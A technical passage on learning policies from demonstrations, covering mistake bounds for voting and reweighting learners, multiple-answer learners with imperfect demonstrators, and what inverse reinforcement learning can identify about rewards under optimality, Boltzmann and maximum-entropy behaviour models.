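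The second theorem shows that this preference can be a bad tie-breaker. Suppose there is only one question. A false rule accepts 100 answers, the true rule accepts 101, and they share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. Each record has probability 1/100 under the false rule's policy and 1/101 under the true rule's policy, so maximizing likelihood selects the false rule. The gap grows with more data, and after 1,000 records the likelihood of the false rule's policy is about 21,000 times as high. That policy picks at random among 100 answers, only one of which is correct, so its accuracy is 1%, whereas a learner that repeated the demonstrated answer would always be right.

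Selecting among uniform policies by likelihood does have a weak guarantee. With enough records, the selected policy gives some correct answer a probability of at least $1/\kappa$ on nearly every question, where $\kappa$ is the largest number of answers that any candidate rule accepts. But $\kappa$ is enormous for essays or proofs, because an acceptable answer can be worded in so many ways.

### Voting among the surviving rules

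In the example with two rules, both accept 0, so the learner doesn't have to work out which rule is true. It could instead give the answer that the most surviving rules accept. Joshi and colleagues analyse this *majority vote* in a setting where questions arrive one at a time. The learner answers, then sees one correct answer from the demonstrator. It never finds out whether its own answer was also correct.

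Majority vote makes at most $|\mathcal{R}|-1$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rules. If all surviving rules accept some common answer, the vote selects such an answer, which must be correct because the true rule is among the survivors. So a mistake can happen only when the surviving rules accept no common answer. Then at least one of them rejects whatever answer the demonstrator gives, and the learner eliminates that rule. Since the true rule always survives, this can happen at most $|\mathcal{R}|-1$ times.

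The number of mistakes can be about that large. Joshi and colleagues construct a class in which the true rule accepts only answer 1, while every other rule accepts 0 on all questions and 1 on all questions but one. Exactly two rules reject 1 on each question. With 1,001 rules and 500 questions, the first vote is 1,000 for answer 0 and 999 for answer 1, so the learner answers 0 and is wrong. The demonstration then eliminates only the two rules that reject 1 on that question, and answer 0 wins the next vote 998 to 997. This pattern continues, so the learner gets all 500 questions wrong.

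If each question had a single right answer, the same vote over 1,001 rules would make at most nine mistakes, because the demonstration after each mistake would eliminate every rule that voted for the winning answer. Here, most of the rules that voted for 0 also accept 1, so the demonstration does not eliminate them.

### The reweighting rule

Joshi and colleagues fix this by giving each rule a weight, initially 1. The learner adds up the weights of the rules that accept each answer and gives the answer with the largest total. After seeing the demonstration, it updates each rule's weight as follows.

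| The rule accepts the demonstrated answer | The rule accepts the learner's answer | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes or no | 0 |
| yes | yes | unchanged |
| yes | no | doubled |

Only the last row differs from majority vote. There, the learner gives more influence to rules that would have counted its answer as a mistake, even though it does not know whether the answer was wrong.

With this change, the learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. To see why, let $a$ be the total weight of the rules that accept only the demonstrated answer, $b$ the weight of those that accept only the learner's answer, and $c$ the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so $b+c\ge a+c$, which gives $b\ge a$. The update adds $a$ to the total weight by doubling and removes at least $b$ by setting weights to zero, so the total weight, which starts at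 $|\mathcal{R}|$, never increases.

Now consider the true rule. It accepts every demonstrated answer, so its weight never becomes zero, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes, its weight is $2^M$. One rule's weight cannot exceed the total, so

$$2^M\le|\mathcal{R}|,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M\le\log_2|\mathcal{R}|.$$

With 1,001 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes. On the construction that defeated majority vote, it makes at most two instead of 500. The first vote is still 1,000 to 999 for the wrong answer, but the true rule's weight then doubles to 2, so the next vote is a tie at 998. If the learner answers that question wrongly too, the true rule's weight rises to 4, and the correct answer wins every later vote.

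To get a policy for new questions from a fixed set of $m$ demonstrations, the learner goes through them once and saves the policy it was using before each one. It then answers each new question with one of these $m$ policies, picked at random. Averaged over possible training sets, its error rate is at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|/m$, however many possible answers there are. With a thousand rules and a thousand demonstrations, this bound is about 1%. Syed and Schapire (2007) had used a similar method for tasks with many steps, but Joshi and colleagues' version needs fewer demonstrations when the demonstrator is always correct.

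The proof applies to every rule that fits all the demonstrations, so the learner does well under all of them at once, without having to break the tie by identifying the true one. The method can require a lot of computation, because a straightforward implementation stores a weight for every candidate rule. If the rules are neural networks with $n$ parameters of 32 bits each, there are up to $2^{32n}$ of them. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for language models as an open problem.

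### What one demonstrated answer can hide

The bound also does not cover infinite classes of rules. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an infinite class that no learner can learn from demonstrations, even though there are only three possible answers. Most rules in the class accept answer 1 on every question, along with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. One rule accepts both 2 and 3 on every question, but never 1.

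Seeing all the correct answers to a single question would be enough to tell whether the exceptional rule is true, and so would learning whether 1 is a correct answer to it. If the rule is true, answering 2 is always correct; otherwise, answering 1 is always correct. But if the demonstrator never gives 1, the records show only 2s and 3s, which fit both cases.

We can calculate how much error this causes. Suppose the questions greatly outnumber the records and the pattern of 2s and 3s is random. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner answers 1 to a new question. If the exceptional rule is true, the learner is wrong with probability $p$. Otherwise, it is wrong with probability $(1-p)/2$, because it can only guess between 2 and 3 when it doesn't answer 1. The larger of these two error rates is smallest when $p=1/3$, which makes both of them one third.

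Even when learning from demonstrations is possible, it can take far more examples than learning from full sets of correct answers. If each question has at most $\ell$ correct answers, Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can grow as $1/\varepsilon^\ell$, while the number of full sets grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. With three correct answers per question, halving the error rate can require eight times as many demonstrations but only about twice as many full sets. Only infinite classes can have the faster growth rate, because Joshi and colleagues' bound holds for any finite class.

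In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) object to judging the learner by the rule that accepts the most demonstrated answers when none of the candidate rules is true. They attribute this standard to Joshi and colleagues, and object that such a rule can also accept many wrong answers. For example, a rule that accepts every answer fits any set of demonstrations perfectly, but it also rates every policy as perfect.

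Pour and colleagues instead count an answer as a mistake if it is not in the set of correct answers. They compare the learner's mistakes with the number of questions on which the best candidate rule gets this set wrong. By that standard, the gap for a learner that sees only demonstrations can grow in proportion to the number of questions, even with just three candidate rules. If the learner also finds out whether each of its own answers was correct, which demonstrations alone may never reveal, the gap grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of questions.

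### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

The reweighting rule above sets a rule's weight to zero after one conflict, so a single wrong demonstration could permanently eliminate the true rule. Joshi and colleagues use gentler updates when the demonstrator may be wrong. For example, the learner could multiply a rule's weight by 1.2 when the rule rejects the learner's answer and by 0.8 when it rejects the demonstrator's. The total weight still never increases. With 1,000 rules and 100 wrong demonstrations, the true rule's final weight after $M$ mistakes by the learner is $1.2^M\times0.8^{100}$. This cannot exceed the starting total of 1,000, so $M$ is at most 160.

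The learner may therefore make more mistakes than the demonstrator. To come within $\varepsilon$ of an imperfect demonstrator's value, Joshi and colleagues' method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ when the demonstrator is always correct. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that no method that gives a single answer can improve on the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate in general. They also show that the $1/\varepsilon$ rate is achievable, however poor the demonstrator, if the learner may give two or more answers and only the best one counts.

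Their explanation uses one question with two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$. A learner that guesses at random is right half the time, which is $2\varepsilon$ worse than the demonstrator. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator, it must learn which answer is slightly more common in the demonstrations.

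With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time. In 100 records, the correct answer leads by 4 on average, but chance typically changes the lead by about 10 in either direction. In 10,000 records, the average lead is 400 and the typical chance variation is about 100, so the correct answer is clear. The lead grows in proportion to the number of records, while the variation grows only with its square root, so a bias half as large takes four times as many records to detect.

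A learner that can give two answers gives both $a$ and $b$. One of them must be correct, so the learner needs no records. In larger problems it can't list every answer, but it only has to include a good one among its choices, without working out which is best. Chakraborty and Ma describe this as replacing an estimation problem with a coverage problem.

Their algorithm also keeps weights on rules. It picks $k$ answers one at a time, each time choosing the answer with the largest total weight of accepting rules, counting only rules that accept none of its earlier picks. Each pick therefore adds at least as much new weight as the demonstrator's answer would have. As a result, the rules that accept at least one of the learner's answers but not the demonstrator's have at least $k$ times the total weight of the rules that accept the demonstrator's answer but none of the learner's.

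This lets the algorithm increase weights by more than it reduces them. With two answers, it multiplies a rule's weight by 1.5 if the rule accepts only the demonstrator's answer, and by 0.75 if it accepts only the learner's. Suppose the learner does worse than the demonstrator on one question and better on another. The true rule's weight is then multiplied by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so it grows. With the one-answer method's factors of 1.2 and 0.8, it would be multiplied by 0.96, and many such pairs of questions would steadily reduce it. Because this can't happen with two answers, the learner's net deficit against the demonstrator stays below a fixed limit, however many questions there are. For 1,000 rules, that limit is 17.

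Additional answers also reduce the effect of having many candidate rules. For a demonstrator who was always correct, Joshi and colleagues had shown that $k$ answers reduce the maximum number of mistakes from $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ to $\log_{k+1}|\mathcal{R}|$. With 1,000 rules, nine answers reduce it from nine to three. Chakraborty and Ma prove a similar improvement for imperfect demonstrators. To come within 0.01 of the demonstrator's value with 95% probability, their bound requires about 4,000 demonstrations with two answers and about 1,750 with sixteen. They also show that this benefit of extra answers can disappear at high accuracy if one policy must match the demonstrator under every candidate rule at once, although the improvement from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ remains.

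These results assume that only the learner's best answer counts. That is reasonable for a computer program that someone can test or a proof that software can check, but it is a large assumption elsewhere. Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much worse the results would be with an imperfect checker. In their two-answer example, a user who receives both $a$ and $b$ and cannot tell which is correct still has to guess.

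## Which rankings follow from rewards inferred from the examples?

Likelihood and consistency give a learner little basis for comparing policies that act unlike the demonstrator. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every state, so inverse reinforcement learning can rank all policies by expected return, including those that have nothing in common with the examples. It can also rank some policies above the demonstrator's own, which likelihood never allows. But the rewards for actions the demonstrator never tried must come from assumptions.

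### Three models of how reward produces behaviour

A learner needs a behaviour model to infer reward from actions. Most current algorithms use one of three, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Two of these models use the *optimal action value* $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

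The *optimality model* assumes that the demonstrator never takes an inferior action:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\quad\text{only if}\quad Q^*(s,a)=\max_{a'}Q^*(s,a').$$

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used this assumption when they introduced the problem formally.

People make mistakes, so Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with evidence from the demonstrator's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. Their demonstrator takes better actions more often, but not always:

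$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

This is the *Boltzmann* or *softmax* model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how reliable the demonstrator is. When $\beta$ is near zero, the demonstrator's choices are almost random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach the choices predicted by the optimality model.

The third model grew out of work by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In its later *maximum causal entropy* form, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

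$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when a policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The resulting policy is also a softmax, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and with action values that include future bonuses.

The last two models can predict different behavior from the same reward. Suppose going left ends a task with a reward of 1, while going right leads to ten options worth 0.9 each. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and no discounting, the Boltzmann demonstrator goes left 52% of the time, because left is slightly better. The maximum-entropy demonstrator goes left only 10% of the time, because going right leaves more ways to act. In a task with a single choice, like the running example, the two models make the same predictions because no later choices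 follow.

### The reward inferred in the running example

Suppose the learner assumes a softmax demonstrator with $\beta=1$ and a reward proportional to the answer's length. B is 100 words longer than A, and the demonstrator gave B six times for every four times it gave A. Under a softmax, the logarithm of that ratio equals the difference in reward, so the reward per 100 words is $\ln(6/4)=0.405$. The inferred rewards are therefore 0.405 for A, 0.81 for B and 4.05 for the 1,000-word answer C.

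| Policy | Expected inferred reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | 4.05 | 0 |
| AllB | 0.81 | 1 |
| Leak | 0.68 | 0.911 |
| Match | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The inferred reward correctly ranks AllB above Match, which likelihood gets wrong. But it also ranks the worst policy first, by a wide margin, and puts Leak above Match because Leak sometimes gives the padded answer. The records support the claim that the demonstrator favours 200 words over 100, but the assumption of proportionality extended this to 1,000 words.

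A different reward function, which falls by 0.405 for every 100 words of distance from a 200-word ideal, fits the records equally well. It assigns −0.405 to A, 0 to B and −3.24 to C. It gives A and B the same probabilities as before, but it ranks the four policies in the order of their true values.

The learner must also know which answers were available. If it wrongly believed that the demonstrator could have given C, the best-fitting reward proportional to length would be about −0.36 per 100 words. The sign changes because a demonstrator who liked length would very likely have given some 1,000-word answers, and the examples contain none. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in 2020 and found that it can be catastrophic in some cases. Here it happens to rank AllC last, but it also ranks AllB below Match and Leak.

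| Assumptions, with a softmax demonstrator | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Reward proportional to length | AllC, AllB, Leak, Match |
| Reward highest at 200 words | AllB, Match, Leak, AllC |
| Reward proportional to length, C wrongly thought available | Match, Leak, AllB, AllC |

### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function that fits the demonstrations under a given behaviour model. Ng and Russell characterised this set for the optimality model. If reward depends only on the state, then the current state's reward is the same whatever the demonstrator does next, and only the value of the next state matters. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

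$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'),$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each next state and $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from $s'$ onwards. Since $V^\pi$ is a weighted sum of rewards, these are linear inequalities, and a computer can check them easily.

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. So the feasible set under the optimality model always contains a reward that ties all policies, however many demonstrations there are.

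In the running example, the optimality model makes A and B equally good because the demonstrator gave both. This rules out the true values, 0.8 and 1, and ties Match with AllB. The softmax model allows the true values, which fit the observed frequencies exactly if $\beta$ is about 2.03, since multiplying the 0.2 difference in value by $\beta$ then gives the required 0.405. Neither model limits the reward for C, because the demonstrator could not have chosen it.

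### Which changes of reward leave the ranking alone

Some differences among feasible rewards don't affect the ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

The simplest way to change rewards without changing how they rank policies is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is *potential shaping*, which picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory, the potential of each state after the starting state $s_0$ is added once and subtracted once, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount.

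The cleaning robot starts on its dock, with $\gamma=0.9$. One reward function gives it 1 for every step of cleaning the kitchen, and another gives it 9 for moving to the kitchen and nothing afterwards. A robot that leaves at the first step has a return of 9 under both, since $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$. The functions differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the dock, so every policy has the same return under both.

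The remaining change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose an action takes the robot to the attic or the bedroom with equal probability. Adding 100 to the reward for reaching the attic and subtracting 100 from the reward for reaching the bedroom leaves the expected reward unchanged. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*, which also includes any change to the reward for a transition that never happens.

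Far more changes preserve only the set of optimal policies. It is possible to choose a new value $\psi(s)$ for every state and then set the rewards so that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')\big]\le\psi(s),$$

with equality only for the actions that were already optimal. Inferior actions can then be worse by any amount. In the running example, rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0 for A, B and C have the same optimal policy as rewards of 0.1, 1 and 0.9. But the first function ranks always giving A above AllC and the second ranks it below.

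### What unlimited data can identify

In 2023, Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the reward function a learner could recover if it knew the demonstrator's policy exactly. They left open the question of how all policies are ordered, which the 2024 theorem resolved.

| Behaviour model | Changes of reward that the policy can't reveal | What the learner can recover in the same environment |
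|---|---|---|
| Optimality | All changes that keep the same optimal actions | The optimal policies, but generally not the full ordering |
| Boltzmann | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The full ordering |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The full ordering |

The result for the optimality model assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. Even then, the demonstrator's policy does not in general determine the full ordering of policies unless there is one state and two actions.

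A perfect demonstrator therefore reveals less than a fallible one. Perfect choices show which action is best, but not by how much. When a softmax demonstrator makes mistakes, the frequency of each wrong action shows how much worse it is than the best one. If the demonstrator in the running example had been able to give C and had followed a softmax on the true values, C would have appeared about 7% of the time. With enough records, that frequency would show that C is much worse than A.

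For the maximum causal entropy model, a short calculation gives a reward that orders policies correctly. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the action's value minus a term that depends only on the state, so

$$\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]-V(s),$$

where $V$ is the demonstrator's value function with the entropy bonuses included. The right-hand side is the true reward plus potential shaping, with $V$ as the potential (and its value at the next state averaged over outcomes). So if the model is right, a learner who knows the demonstrator's probabilities can use their logarithms as the reward.

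A learner that sees only trajectories has less information. Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrators take every action with some probability, so their trajectories eventually include every reachable state. But an optimal demonstrator may never enter large parts of the environment. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards there can vary widely, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the demonstrator to go there.

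### Wrong models and new environments

The guarantee of a correct ordering depends heavily on the behaviour model being right. According to Skalse and Abate, a learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator always recovers the full ordering if it is wrong only about $\beta$, since this error rescales the reward. Any other error can make the ordering wrong for some reward functions. The same is true of the maximum-entropy model, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. Under the optimality model, no error preserves the ordering for every reward function.

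Recovering only the optimal policies is easier. The Boltzmann model recovers them for any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Suppose a demonstrator gave answer B 60% of the time and answers A and C 20% each. A Boltzmann learner would correctly rank B first, but it would rank A and C as equally good, even though A's true value is 0.8 and C's is 0.

Moving to a new environment is risky even if the behaviour model is right. The two reward functions for the cleaning robot agreed on every policy at $\gamma=0.9$. If the robot can also choose a one-off job worth 5, the kitchen still wins by 9 to 5 under both functions at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=0.5$, the kitchen is worth only 1 under the function that pays 1 per step, so the one-off job wins, but the kitchen still wins under the function that pays 9 on arrival. No amount of behaviour recorded at $\gamma=0.9$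 could have shown which function was right.

Changes in how the environment works have the same effect. If the chance of reaching the attic rises from 50% to 60%, the rewards of +100 and −100 no longer cancel, and the action gains 20 in expected reward. Skalse and Abate measure such disagreements with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when the two functions rank all policies the same way and never exceeds 1. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function can't do much harm as measured by the other. But two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be at a distance of 1 in the new environment if even one transition probability differs.

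These theorems cover all possible rewards, including contrived ones with huge values that cancel. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards may do much better in practice, but its rankings would then depend on that preference as well as on the demonstrations.

### Ranking by the agreement of all feasible rewards

Instead of choosing one feasible reward, a learner could rank policies only where all feasible rewards agree. Policy X then ranks at least as high as policy Y if

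$$J(X,R)\ge J(Y,R)\quad\text{for every feasible }R,$$

where $J$ is expected return. X beats Y if, in addition, its return is strictly higher under at least one of these rewards. If some feasible rewards favour X and others favour Y, the pair stays unranked.

This is a partial order with ties, and it can rank very few pairs of policies. In the running example, under the softmax model with a separate reward for each answer, all feasible rewards put B above A, so AllB ranks above Match. But C's reward can take any value, and every other comparison among the four policies depends on it. The order therefore ranks one of the six pairs, correctly, and leaves the other five open.

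Under the optimality model, the demonstrator always comes out on top. The feasible set contains exactly those rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, so no policy that the demonstrator could have followed has a higher return under any of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, express this in terms of occupancy measures. Every feasible reward $r$ satisfies

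$$r\cdot(\mu_{\text{demonstrator}}-\mu_\pi)\ge 0\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

A learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator and trusts only unanimous comparisons therefore has no reason to depart from the demonstrator's policy. Other policies can tie for first place, however, and the learner could choose one of those instead. If C had been available, for example, Match and AllB would have tied for first, with Leak below them and AllC last. Since C was not available, AllC and Leak are unranked against both Match and AllB.

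### Choosing one reward from the set

A learner that has to act may need to choose between policies that the feasible rewards rank differently. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides the existing approaches into three groups. "Best-case" methods optimise any feasible reward, which works well if it is close to the true one. The other two groups consider how far a policy falls short of the best policy under each feasible reward. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest shortfall, and "on-average" methods minimise the average shortfall under some weighting of the rewards.

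The three approaches lead to quite different policies in the running example if we keep the softmax model with $\beta=1$ and let each answer's reward lie anywhere between −1 and 1, as long as B exceeds A by 0.405. A best-case method might choose AllB or AllC, depending on which reward it picks. The worst-case method gives B 56% of the time and C 44%. Always giving B could fall short by 1.595 if C is excellent, and always giving C could fall short by 2 if C is terrible, so the method mixes the two to limit the largest possible shortfall. Its true value is only 0.56. Guarding against a missed opportunity is different from being cautious, and a learner that measured its worst case relative to the demonstrator would behave differently.

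Expected return is linear in the reward, so the on-average method can minimise the average shortfall just by optimising the average reward. If all the allowed rewards have equal weight, the averages are −0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C. These averages put the four policies in the right order, but only because C's reward is completely unknown, which places its average halfway between the other two. A policy that always gave A would rank below AllC.

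Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to the possible rewards can favour some policies over others. Suppose going left ends a task with one outcome, while going right leads to a choice between two others. If the rewards for the three outcomes are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the best outcome is on the right two thirds of the time. Under this prior, even before the learner has seen any demonstrations, a demonstrator is more likely to go right than left, only because there are more outcomes on the right.

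Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by limiting the size of the value functions that a reward produces instead of the size of the reward itself. Under this weighting, every policy that the behaviour model allows is equally likely in the original environment. (The model must also set a minimum probability for each action if the demonstrator is stochastic.) The average of the feasible rewards, or *reward centroid*, then has a simple formula. Up to scale and a constant, it is

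| Behaviour model | Centroid reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Optimality | 1 if the demonstrator takes $a$ in $s$, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy | $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann | $\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\big)$ |

The formula for the optimality model applies to states that the demonstrator visits. The other two require the demonstrator to reach every state. If the behaviour model is right, the policy that maximises the centroid in the original environment is also optimal under the true reward.

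In practice, the algorithm estimates the probabilities from the records and raises any below a fixed minimum to that minimum, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With a minimum of 0.01, the maximum-entropy centroid gives A −0.92, B −0.51 and C −4.6 in the running example. It ranks the four policies correctly, but only by treating the absence of C as a rejection. The ranking would be the same if C had been excellent but unavailable.

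The formulas also differ in how much data they need. Suppose a deterministic demonstrator visits 100 states, each appearing in at least 10% of trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli's bound then guarantees that 77 trajectories are enough to find the exact centroid for the optimality model with 95% probability. For the maximum-entropy model, with five actions per state and a minimum probability of 0.01, the bound for an error of 0.1 requires about 180 million trajectories. That figure is an upper limit and probably far too pessimistic, but there is a real reason for the difference, since only the maximum-entropy learner has to estimate how often the demonstrator takes rare actions.

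Lazzati and Metelli also tested the centroids in small grid worlds where the arrow actions now moved the learner the opposite way. The resulting policies were similar to those that best matched the demonstrator's original occupancy measure. So the centroids tend to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour, unlike the reward proportional to length, which favours something the demonstrator never did.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

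The optimality model is too strict if the demonstrator makes mistakes, as the one in the running example does. Kim and colleagues relax it by giving each demonstrator $k$ an allowance $\varepsilon_k$. A reward is feasible for a demonstrator if their expected return under it is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best possible, and the learner keeps only the rewards that are feasible for every demonstrator. The rewards for all state-action pairs must be non-negative and sum to 1, so that the allowances have a fixed meaning.

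If C had been available in the running example, the true values on this scale would be 0.444 for A, 0.556 for B and 0 for C, and the demonstrator would fall short of the best policy by 0.044. An allowance of 0.05 for mistakes therefore keeps the true reward in the feasible set and ensures that AllC can't outrank Match by more than 0.05 under any feasible reward. But with this allowance, AllB and Match are no longer ranked, because some feasible rewards put A slightly above B.

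More demonstrators can make up for this. Adding one never enlarges the feasible set, and Kim and colleagues show that the set must shrink if the allowance is below $f/m$. Here $m$ is the number of state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators visited between them, and $f$ is the fraction of its discounted time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. With 50 pairs visited and 20% of the new demonstrator's time spent elsewhere, the bound is 0.004. This is strict, although the average reward is also tiny when all rewards sum to 1.

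Two further theorems limit how far the best policy can fall short under any reward that remains feasible. Both assume that the allowances are large enough to keep the true reward feasible. In the first, the shortfall is small if the demonstrators' allowances are small and some weighted average of their occupancy measures is close to the best policy's. The second requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's allowance rules it out. That demonstrator doesn't have to be close to the best policy, but it must already be near the limit of its allowance under some correct reward, so that moving from that reward towards the wrong one takes the demonstrator over that limit.

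This makes it possible to learn from demonstrators who each know only part of a task. Kim and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The researchers compared their method with a maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward to all the data, and measured how far the best policy fell short under the inferred reward.

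| Test | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second test, most demonstrators walk past any given portal, so a method that associates frequent behaviour with high reward learns to ignore it. The feasible-set method needs only one demonstrator who uses the portal. No demonstrator could use all 20 shortcuts, but the inferred reward ranked the policy that uses them all close to first.

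The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and called the others incorrectly. The researchers measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with at most one mistake. The feasible-set method did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would achieve, because it had learned to reward common mistakes.

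The feasible set still contains the constant reward, so the method needs a rule for choosing a reward from the set. Kim and colleagues select the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a policy known or assumed to be much worse. When fine-tuning a language model, this policy can be the pretrained model. If there is no natural choice, they suggest a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Someone must also set the allowances. If nobody knows how good the demonstrators are, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous allowances and tightening them while checking performance, which requires evidence from outside the demonstrations.

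### Separating goals from errors

All these methods assume something about how the demonstrator makes mistakes. It would be better to learn that from the data too, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a learner can't tell from behaviour alone which actions serve a person's goals and which are errors.

The ten records in the running example fit a demonstrator who usually chooses what they like, one who usually chooses what they dislike, and one who has no preference. More records would not show which explanation is correct. But if reward is proportional to length, AllC ranks first under the first explanation, the ranking reverses under the second, and all four policies tie under the third.

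Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple theories would not eliminate the second and third explanations, which seem perverse but are hardly more complicated than the first. The second reverses the sign of the reward and makes the demonstrator seek low rewards instead of high ones, which adds only a few symbols to the description. The third keeps the rule that produces the behaviour and drops the claim that the person wants anything. The result may even be simpler than a realistic account, which has to describe both human goals and human biases.

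One way around the impossibility result is to add information by learning about people's errors separately, from tasks where the goal is already known. This works only if people make the same kinds of errors in tasks where the goal is not known. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the behaviour model and the reward in two steps in 2019 and found significant practical difficulties.

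Another reply is that a weak assumption may be enough. A demonstrator who is nearly optimal under one reward is nearly the worst possible under its opposite, so Kim and colleagues' allowances rule out the reversed reward unless the demonstrator's behavior makes little difference to the score. They don't rule out a reward that scores every policy the same, so the method needs a poor policy for comparison.

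A learner could also start from what psychologists know about human decisions. For example, people often discount the future differently from the standard models, and many avoid risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which less accurate models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, while more accurate ones reduced them. This suggests that a model can be useful without being perfect. But to call a choice a bias, psychologists must already have a view of what the person was trying to achieve, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this view can't come from the choice itself.

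## When do imitation and inferred rewards pick the same policy?

A learner can infer a reward from demonstrations, optimise it, and arrive at the same policy that imitation ranks first. In the running example, this happens if the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, assuming a maximum-entropy demonstrator, and then acts with the same amount of randomness it assumed. Even then, the two methods rank the other policies differently.

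### One winner, two orderings

Suppose that only A and B are available, and the learner uses the reward fitted earlier, 0.405 per 100 words. To act with the assumed randomness, it maximises expected reward plus entropy. For a single choice, that total is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]+H(\pi)=\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_R),$$

where $\pi_R(a)=e^{R(a)}/Z$ is the softmax policy for the reward, and $Z=\sum_a e^{R(a)}$ is the same for every policy. Here $\pi_R$ gives A 40% of the time and B 60%, so it is Match. The learner therefore ranks policies by their divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{Match})$, while likelihood ranks them by $\mathrm{KL}(\text{Match}\,\|\,\pi)$. Both divergences are zero for Match and positive for every other policy, but they can put the others in a different order.

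| Policy | Imitation score | Inferred reward plus entropy | Inferred reward alone | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | −6.73 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| A 95%, B 5% | −18.2 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| AllB | −∞ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |

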